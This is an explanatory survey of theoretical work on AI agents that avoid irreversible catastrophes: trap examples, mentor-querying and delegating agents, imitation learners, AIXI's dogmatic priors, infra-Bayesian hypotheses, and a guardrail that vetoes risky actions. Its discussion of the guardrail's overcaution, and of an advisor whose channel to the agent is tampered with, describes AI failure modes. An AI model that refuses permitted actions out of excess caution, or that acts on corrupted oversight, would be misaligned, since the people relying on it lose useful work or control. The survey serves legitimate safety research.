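Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends this rate to games where the agent can't see the state directly. The opponent must use a fixed rule that reacts smoothly to changes in the agent's policy, and the agent's observations must reveal enough about the state over a few steps. The agent then works in long stretches called epochs:

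1. It keeps a set of models of the game and the opponent's reactions that fit the data so far.
2. It finds the model and policy that together promise the highest reward, and follows that policy for the whole epoch.
3. It ends the epoch early if the new data contradict the model. Otherwise, the limit on an epoch's length doubles each time, so about 13 epochs would cover 10,000 episodes.

For episodes of a fixed length, the opponent's memory of m episodes adds only a term of order m log T to the regret, because the agent rarely changes its policy. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, even if the agent sees the state and the opponent never reacts.

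This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound for bandits with switching costs. In that game, the losses keep drifting, so the agent has to keep switching to compare its actions. Here, the rules of the game and the opponent's reactions stay the same, so the agent can learn them by following one policy at a time for long stretches.

Arora's result also covers opponents that never completely forget earlier episodes, as long as the influence of those episodes shrinks geometrically. All these positive results need the effects of past actions to fade, whether through limited memory, fast mixing or a policy value that the agent can still reach from any history. Without such fading, as when an action causes permanent loss, an agent may discover the best policy too late to benefit from it.

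## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

An agent has two buttons, A and B. One pays 1 every time the agent presses it. The other pays nothing and permanently disconnects both buttons, so the agent never earns anything again. In one possible world A is the good button, and in another B is. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first press.

Suppose the agent's first press is A with probability p. If B is the good button, the agent's expected regret over T rounds is at least pT. If A is the good button, the expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. These bounds add up to T, so in at least one of the two cases the expected regret is at least T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Refusing to press either button doesn't help, because the regret is then T in both cases.

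*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of this example and calls the dead state a *trap*, meaning a state that forces regret proportional to T once an agent enters it. The opponent who never forgives a particular opening move also sets a trap, but that opponent has to know the agent's algorithm. The button example needs no opponent, because the agent can't distinguish the two worlds without taking an action that is fatal in one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can neither neglect an untried action, since it might lead to paradise, nor risk it, since it might lead to disaster.

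Outside information can reduce the agent's expected regret. If the agent has good evidence that A is safe with a probability of 99%, it can press A and expect a regret of only 100 over 10,000 rounds. Expected regret still grows in proportion to T, but the rate depends on what the agent knew before its first press.

### Why sublinear regret allows disasters

With 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's total loss may exceed the best policy's by up to 107. That is a good result if a loss of 1 means a missed sale, but if it means a fatal crash, the bound allows 107 more crashes than the best policy would have had. Sublinear regret can keep growing forever, so guaranteeing it does not limit the total number of crashes.

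Ordinary regret also leaves out most of the loss from a trap. After a wrong first press, the agent's ordinary regret stays at 1, while its policy regret is T.

The usual theory avoids the problem by assuming that traps don't exist or don't count:

- Standard online learning uses ordinary regret, which leaves out the lasting effects of the agent's actions.
- Episodic learning resets the agent at regular intervals. If someone reconnected the buttons every 100 rounds, a wrong first press would cost 100, and the agent would know the right button from then on.
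- Other work assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent could reconnect the buttons itself in 50 rounds, the mistake would cost about 50.

Under these assumptions, an agent can safely learn by trial and error. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. For example, if an agent has 10 actions, one of them fatal, and picks one at random in 1% of rounds, it has a 0.1% chance per round of picking the fatal action at random. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

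Developers could let the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator if the simulator is accurate enough. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulator could anticipate everything clients might need.

### Losses too large for the standard bounds

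One way to model catastrophes is to keep the bandit game and make some losses enormous. Suppose each action has an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 and some probability of causing a catastrophe, which is as bad as losing 10^20 ordinary rewards. The action's payoff is then

reward − 10^20 × (probability of catastrophe).

Widening the range of possible losses from 1 to 10^20 raises EXP3's regret bound for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds from 679 to about 679 × 10^20. An agent could therefore choose an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe in 679 of those rounds without exceeding the bound.

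A useful bound is possible if the agent can request a check before an action takes effect. A checked action does nothing and earns nothing, but the check reveals its reward and its risk. The agent also needs, for every action, an estimate of the risk that is never too low. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It sets a limit z on the expected cost of catastrophe that it will accept in one round.
2. It requests a check with a probability equal to the estimated cost divided by z, and always does so if the estimated cost is z or more. It never lets this probability fall below a base rate γ.
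3. It runs EXP3 on the payoffs from checked rounds, divided by the probability of checking, and counts any catastrophe cost above z as z.

The cap in step 3 is harmless, because an action whose true cost exceeds z never takes effect. EXP3 never receives a payoff larger than about z/γ, whatever the true cost of a catastrophe. With z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6), both the regret and the number of checks are of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, that is 100,000 each, before constant factors.

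The bound on checks needs two more assumptions. One action must always be free of risk, so that an agent with low regret can't choose risky actions often. The risk estimates must also not be too high overall, or the agent would check almost everything.

The estimates are the weak point, because nobody can measure such small risks from experience. Over a million rounds z is 10, so even an action with a risk of one in 10^19 needs a check every time. A permanently safe action may not exist either. Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but not for a car in fast traffic.

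### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid estimating tiny risks if it can ask someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input x in each round and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action he would take.

The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the *product* of its payoffs, and

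regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

Adding up payoffs would make a dangerous agent look good. If an agent has a 0.01% risk of an irreversible mistake in each of 10,000 rounds, its average payoff is 0.9999, but the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of never making such a mistake, is 0.37. The goal is therefore for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

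The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice it could observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the mentor's action for input x′ is y′, then taking y′ for input x lowers the payoff by at most L × (distance between x and x′) compared with the mentor's action for x, for some constant L.

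The 2025 paper illustrates this assumption with spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3 mm, so a treatment that suits one should suit the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail if distance were measured by size alone. A better measure would put the two spots far apart.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with local generalization, the mentor's policy can be too complicated to learn from a few questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear in T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are drawn independently from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows all of them in advance.

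The construction is easiest to follow with numbers. Let L be 1 and let the game last 1,000,000 rounds:

1. Divide the interval into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe.
2. The safe action has no risk. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 0.00005 in the middle, which is as steep as L allows.
3. A question about one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and it picks the wrong action there about half the time.
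4. The agent therefore takes at least 450,000 wrong actions on average, with an average risk of 0.000025. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about exp(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

There must be far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

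### When asking works

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary online game. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension. Another is a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. With a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be slightly blurred, like the questions that make thresholds learnable. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then works like this:

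1. Replace the class with a finite pool of policies that closely approximates it, and give each policy a weight.
2. In a small random fraction of rounds, ask the mentor. Use Hedge to reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and look at the action it recommends.
4. Among the inputs that triggered a question because they were unfamiliar, find the nearest one for which the mentor took that same action. If it is too far away, the current input is unfamiliar too, so ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

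Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the damage from each one. If the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor must have taken the same action on a nearby input. By local generalization, the additional risk is therefore at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

For one-dimensional inputs, L = 1 and a million rounds, the theorem implies that the agent asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. The agent chooses its distance limit and its rate of asking to suit the number of rounds, T, so in a longer game it accepts less risk per round from the start.

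Both figures get much worse as inputs gain dimensions, because the agent needs familiar examples in every direction. In n dimensions, the agent asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions and its regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring logarithms. With 10 dimensions and a million rounds, that is about 720,000 questions and an added risk of 52%.

Local generalization is essential because, without it, a single disagreement with the mentor could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can't reliably avoid all disagreements, even with a finite VC dimension and blurred inputs.

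### Earning reward in a world without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets and mistakes that may be irreversible. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned on its own path from the same starting state. An agent in Hell therefore has large regret if the mentor would have gone to Heaven.

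The agent uses a similar algorithm and needs no new step to pursue reward. Local generalization now also applies to the next state. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states barely change, so the agent's states are distributed almost as the mentor's would be. If the algorithm's total added risk of catastrophe is at most r for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in the decision process is at most (T + 1) × r. Because r approaches zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

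Over T rounds in n dimensions, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in 10. In 10 dimensions, halving the average regret takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs perfect measurements of how similar two states are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem in machine learning.

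### Penalizing novelty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious without measuring distances. Their agent starts with a prior over possible environments and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments where the reward can fall to −L, where L is large.

After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from trying something new and could lose a lot. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 from familiar behavior. A new plan offers a reward of 1 but might lead to −1,000 instead. The plan is attractive only if the agent thinks the chance of the bad outcome is below about 1 in 10,000.

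A mentor chooses the next action if the agent's expected average reward falls to −1 or below. A mentor also takes over at random times for longer stretches, so that the agent can discover good strategies without exploring on its own. These random interventions start in round t with probability t^(−1/3).

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as the best mentor's. But they compare the two from the agent's actual situation in each round, so a trap that the agent has already entered doesn't count against it. A separate safety theorem covers any event whose first occurrence can be detected by a short enough computer program that monitors everything that happens. The agent never triggers such an event on its own unless a mentor has already triggered it. If the mentors are safe, the agent therefore avoids every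 disaster that such a program can detect, but the theorem doesn't cover disasters that only a longer program could detect.

The mentors may have to work for a long time. If each round's reward counts 1% less than the previous round's, the suggested schedule leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million rounds and 26% after a billion.

### Delegating when the hypotheses disagree

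Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. One of them must be true. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state, but may otherwise act badly.

The agent samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the true hypothesis is almost certainly among those remaining and the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose and updates its beliefs based on the choice.

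In the two-button example, the agent delegates its first press to the advisor. An advisor who knows which button is good would never press the other, so the agent learns from the advisor's choice which world it is in and needs no further help.

If the agent plans about h rounds ahead, its regret is at most on the order of h^(3/4), and it delegates at most on the order of h^(1/4) times. For 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. But both also grow like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses they are 1,000 times larger, which makes the regret bound useless for 10,000 rounds.

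An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows more general environments and an infinite list of hypotheses. It also allows for a corrupted advisor, for example through tampering with the channel between advisor and agent, as long as the advisor strongly avoids actions that could lead to this. In effect, the advisor must know the true environment. The post calls this requirement unrealistic but explains that optimality cannot be proved without it. If an action is fatal in one world and necessary in another, and the worlds look the same beforehand, someone has to know which world it is. An advisor who has only beliefs about the world can still help, but the agent then learns to do what is best according to those beliefs.

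### Imitating a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's agent doesn't need a model of the environment. It tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and it hedges over a set of policies that the demonstrator might be following:

1. It starts with a prior over these policies and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
2. It keeps the most probable policies, down to a cutoff that depends on a number α.
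3. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any of these policies gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two policies remain. One takes action A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and the other takes each with 50%. The agent takes A with probability 50% and B with 30%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. If one policy always took A and the other always took B, the agent would always ask.

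As long as the demonstrator's true policy remains in the set, the agent is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action on its own. Asking can raise the action's total probability slightly, because the demonstrator may choose it when asked. If the 70–30 policy is the true one, B happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 36%, which is 1.2 times as often as if the demonstrator always acted. These factors can multiply over many rounds, so the guarantee also depends on the agent asking less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, and that an event remains unlikely if it would have been sufficiently unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout.

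They also simulated a travel agency whose three clients leave if the restaurant recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The test shows that the method can work with few questions, but they had deliberately included the true policy in the set.

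An agent may need to ask many more questions if its hypotheses are wrong in an unfortunate pattern. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the imitator, gives the example of an agent that has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and must make 1,000 decisions. In one decision, all 999 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. In each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The hypotheses split 999 to 1 every time, so the agent has to ask about every decision. The number of questions can thus grow in proportion to 1 divided by the true policy's prior probability, and that probability might be astronomically small for a realistic model of a person.

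A reply in the same discussion sketches a rule for yes-or-no decisions that needs fewer questions. Suppose the true policy has a prior probability of at least δ, and the hypotheses that could lead the agent into a catastrophe have a total prior probability of at most m. The agent acts only if all remaining hypotheses give the same answer or if one answer's probability exceeds the other's by more than m. Otherwise it asks. Early questions each eliminate about half of the remaining probability, and later ones each eliminate at least one hypothesis, so the agent needs roughly log(1/m) + m/δ questions. With δ at one in a million and m at one in 10,000, that is a little over 100 questions instead of a million. Nobody knows how large m/δ is in practice, and the participant who raised the objection thinks it could be 2^100 or more.

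### Which requirement is hardest to meet?

| Method | Required of the mentor | Required of the agent's prior knowledge | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | Is safe, and his actions also suit similar inputs | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy, and a measure of similarity | Nearly as safe as the mentor |
| Penalizing novelty | Is safe whenever he takes over | A prior that includes the true environment | Prospects close to the best mentor's, and no simple disaster that the mentors avoid |
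| Delegating | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list that includes the true environment and advisor | Close to the best possible reward |
| Imitating | Behaves in a way worth copying | A prior that includes the demonstrator's policy, and a rough idea of its probability | Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely |

A mentor who never makes a fatal mistake is hard to find, but people can judge mentors by their records. Several of the guarantees also weaken gradually if the mentor is imperfect. An agent that matches a mentor with a 1% risk of catastrophe has a risk only slightly above 1%.

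The harder requirement, called *realizability*, is that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Nobody can verify this in advance, and the theorems' guarantees don't hold if it is false. The requirement is hardest to meet for agents that need a correct model of their whole environment, because the environment may be far more complex than the agent. An imitator needs a correct model only of the demonstrator, and designers can at least make the imitator larger than the person it imitates.

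## Does a mixture of world models that predicts well also act well?

An agent that only forecasts doesn't need realizability, because the log-loss bound for a Bayesian mixture of world models holds even if all the models are wrong. But to choose between two actions, an agent that plans with the same mixture has to predict where each would lead, and it only sees the result of the one it takes. The log-loss bound covers only what the agent observes, so a model can keep all its weight while being badly wrong about an action the agent never takes.

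### The room nobody leaves

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per round in a room and has two world models that both describe the room perfectly. In the first model, leaving is fatal, so the agent never earns anything again. In the second, it earns 1 per round outside. The agent gives the first model a probability of 95%.

Leaving then has an expected reward of 0.05 per round, so the agent stays. Everything it sees in the room is equally likely under both models, so Bayes' rule keeps it 95% sure that leaving is fatal. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has forecast every observation as well as possible, but if the second model is true, it has earned 9,000 less reward by staying than it would have by leaving.

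Hedge would not get stuck like this, because with full feedback the agent would see the reward for leaving even while it stayed. A bandit algorithm would have to go through the door to find out, which would be disastrous if the first model is true. Staying may therefore be sensible, but only the agent's prior supports it, because its perfect forecasting record is no evidence about the world outside.

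### Universal agents with bad priors

Adding more models to the mixture doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a mixture of all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can simulate. Program length depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine), but this hardly matters for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a constant to the total loss.

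No such result holds for AIXI's actions, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove. Take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and call it π. They construct a prior that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π seems likely to earn more than some small amount ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, the construction works like this:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture.
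2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as this mixture predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, its reward is 0 forever.
3. Give the new environment 100/101 of the weight and the original mixture 1/101. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is also a universal mixture.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so their weights never change. Deviating has an expected average reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the agent sticks to π while it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

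Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. The original mixture has 1/101 of the weight in the new one, so the new mixture's total log loss exceeds the original's by at most ln 101, or about 4.6. The new mixture therefore predicts almost as well, but it can make the agent follow any computable policy that yields a little reward.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, and π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would average by guessing at random. It learns to forecast its own rewards accurately but keeps following π, even though it expects two-thirds of its answers to be wrong.

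The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, and AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. The problem also disappears for an agent that plans further and further ahead if its models include only Markov decision processes in which it can always get back to any state, so that none of them contains a permanent hell.

### What remains of the claims to optimality

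These results undermine the case for calling AIXI optimal. One earlier claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Wherever another policy first acts differently from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. The other policy therefore does worse in that environment.

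Another claim is that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This is true if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But under a prior that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven, AIXI's score is close to 0 and the best score is close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

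Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on the prior. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. But they doubt that this guarantee is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap and then doing as well as possible there. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, which Kosoy's delegating agent uses to draw a hypothesis to act on. In the room example, such an agent would draw the second model 5% of the time and walk out.

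### What realizability adds

A Bayesian agent has a guarantee about its actions if its hypotheses include the true environment and are *learnable*. They are learnable if some policy's average regret goes to zero in every environment they describe as the agent plans further ahead. Regret compares the agent with one that follows the best policy for that environment from the start. The two models of the room are not learnable together, because testing the second is fatal if the first is true.

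Matolcsi explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* why these conditions are enough when there are countably many hypotheses. For a finite list, suppose some policy has regret of at most R in every environment. The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the prior-weighted average regret, so its average is also at most R. Regret against the best policy for an environment can't be negative, so the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in an environment with prior probability w is at most R/w. If R is 100 and the true environment has a prior probability of 1%, the agent's regret is at most 10,000, which is small over 10 million rounds.

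If the true environment isn't on the list, its weight w is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The posterior weight then goes to the hypotheses that predict the data best. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, these are the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy counts every detail of the data, including details that don't matter for the decision.

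Suppose an agent decides each day whether to run a machine. Running it earns 1, but an accident costs 1,000. The agent can read the daily log of an identical machine that always runs, which records large orders and accidents. It has two models, which both treat orders and accidents as independent:

| | Chance of a large order | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 1% |
| Model X | 50% | 0.01% |
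| Model Y | 70% | 1% |

Model X's log loss averages 0.036 per day more than a perfect forecaster's, and model Y's averages 0.087 more. After 1,000 days, X usually has more than a billion times Y's weight. X predicts that running the machine earns an average of 0.9 a day, so the agent runs it, but running it actually loses 9 a day. The mixture forecasts about as well as its better model, and more data would only increase X's weight.

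### Failures outside the hypothesis class

A policy that does well in every environment on the agent's list can also fail badly in one that isn't on it. In an example from Matolcsi, one action always loses 1 and the other loses nothing. The policy takes the losing action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks. If the list contains only bandits, where each observation depends only on the current action and chance, the pattern rarely lasts, and the policy's expected regret is at most about 2.2. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the policy loses 1 in every round.

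Even with alternating environments on the list, the same problem arises with other patterns. Matolcsi's next example has a 1 in every position that is *square-free* (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. The rule is simple, but no environment with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long.

A Bayes-optimal policy has no such arbitrary weakness, but a bad prior can still mislead it. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a large reward if the agent keeps taking an action that loses reward until a certain date. If such messages are likely only under hypotheses in which the promise is true, the agent complies. When the promised reward doesn't arrive, a new message contains an apology and a later date, and the agent complies again. Matolcsi shows that the agent can keep complying for a substantial part of its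 planning horizon, even though no hypothesis contains a trap.

This example needs a contrived prior, and a natural one may do better. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a forecaster with a prior based on program length. If every second bit of a sequence is the same, the forecaster learns to predict those bits even when no program could generate the others. Nobody knows whether this still holds when the regular bits have occasional random errors. Matolcsi is also unsure whether there is a similar result for agents that act.

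### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, tries to replace realizability with a weaker assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over observations for each action a, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis M gives a closed convex set of distributions, M(a). The actual distribution can be any member of that set, and it can change from round to round and depend on the agent's past. For example, a robot's designers could give precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range of probabilities for what people will do. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set it gives for the agent's action, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

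The agent values an action by its worst case:

f(a) = the smallest expected reward under any distribution in M(a).

The best such value, V(M), is the largest f(a) over all actions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret against M over T rounds as

T × V(M) − (the agent's expected total reward),

in the worst environment that M allows. The goal is for this regret to be sublinear in T for every hypothesis in the class.

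A two-armed bandit illustrates this guarantee. Suppose the only hypothesis is that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case average rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it could, but its regret against the hypothesis is zero. A stronger guarantee requires a more precise hypothesis in the class, such as "arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6". If that hypothesis is also true, low regret requires an average reward close to 0.6.

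Appel and Kosoy's learning method for a finite class is a prediction market, so the weights are again shares of capital. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's sets. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's reward forecast is too high. This bettor is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even if the actual reward is 0.8.

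The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, because his wealth can't exceed that total. For a class of N hypotheses, the market's total squared distance from any true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, this bound is about 12, however long the game lasts.

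The agent then chooses its actions so that any hypothesis that promises much more reward than the market expects must also disagree with the market's forecasts. Such a hypothesis can't remain credible for long without the market learning from it. In decision problems divided into T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the resulting regret is of order

H√(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. For 10 states, two actions, five steps and a million episodes, that is about 224,000, when the largest possible regret is a million. Appel and Kosoy don't have an efficient algorithm that achieves this bound. Because it relies on episodes, the result also doesn't solve the problem of traps.

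### A first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, presented what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. One of their tests has two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a probability, which may be wrong:

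| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. An agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

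This tests bad priors more than missing hypotheses, because every agent's hypotheses include both types of world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and their regret bounds are still linear.

### How strong are the general guarantees?

Matolcsi judges the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners to be "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. The square-free pattern illustrates the improvement. Suppose 1s are unpleasant for the agent, and its class includes the rule "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, and anything may happen otherwise". An adversary bound by this rule could show a 1 in two-thirds of the rounds. The square-free pattern has a 1 in about 61% of them, so the adversary would give up little by producing it, and would gain a lot if the pattern made the agent take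 actions that harmed it. A policy with that weakness therefore has high regret under the rule, so the rule helps protect the agent even though it describes the pattern only roughly.

The protection fails when the agent's life goes much better than any hypothesis can explain. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. An adversary would never have allowed that much good luck just to trick the agent into touching the stove, so the policy can have low regret under every hypothesis and still touch it. Hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of life can be on average would help, but Matolcsi sees no way to state them. A limit over a fixed number of rounds can turn out to be false if good and bad periods keep getting longer, and a limit over the agent's whole life can take half that life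 to test.

### Searching for a cautious hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues keep ordinary hypotheses and use them to veto actions. Before an agent acts, a guardrail searches for a hypothesis that is still plausible and gives the action a high probability of causing harm. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a chosen limit.

Their main bound allows the data to depend on the past, including the agent's own actions. It uses a number α between 0 and 1:

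1. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
2. Take the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives the action.
3. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this maximum, at any time or for any action.

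The proof resembles the argument for the gambler who monitors a model for shifts. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory's posterior probability stays above α, so the theory is never dropped and its predictions count even for actions that nobody has tried.

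The bound therefore requires a countable class that contains the true theory with a positive prior probability. That theory must be right about harm as well as the data. Whoever sets α also needs a lower limit on this prior probability, which is hard to know for a realistic world model. If the class omits the true theory, every theory in it might underestimate the danger.

Even when the truth is included, the guardrail can be much too cautious. Suppose the agent in the room is 95% sure that the outside is safe. It would leave if it planned by expected reward. But the probability that leaving is fatal stays at 5%, so with α = 0.01 the guardrail never lets the agent leave.

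Bengio and colleagues found the same tension in simulations of a 10-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. One of 1,024 equally likely theories was true, so a guarantee with δ = 5% required α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the theories' harm estimates, weighted by posterior probability, but has no such guarantee.

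The open problems they list include how to limit this overcaution and how to derive similar bounds from theories that explain only part of the world, so that no single theory in the class has to be right about everything.

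## What happens when hedging agents meet each other or a strategic opponent?

An opponent in a repeated game usually cares about its own payoff, not about hurting the agent. It may be learning too, or it may know how the agent learns and plan accordingly. Hedge's regret bound holds in either case, but how much it helps the agent depends on the game.

### Zero-sum games

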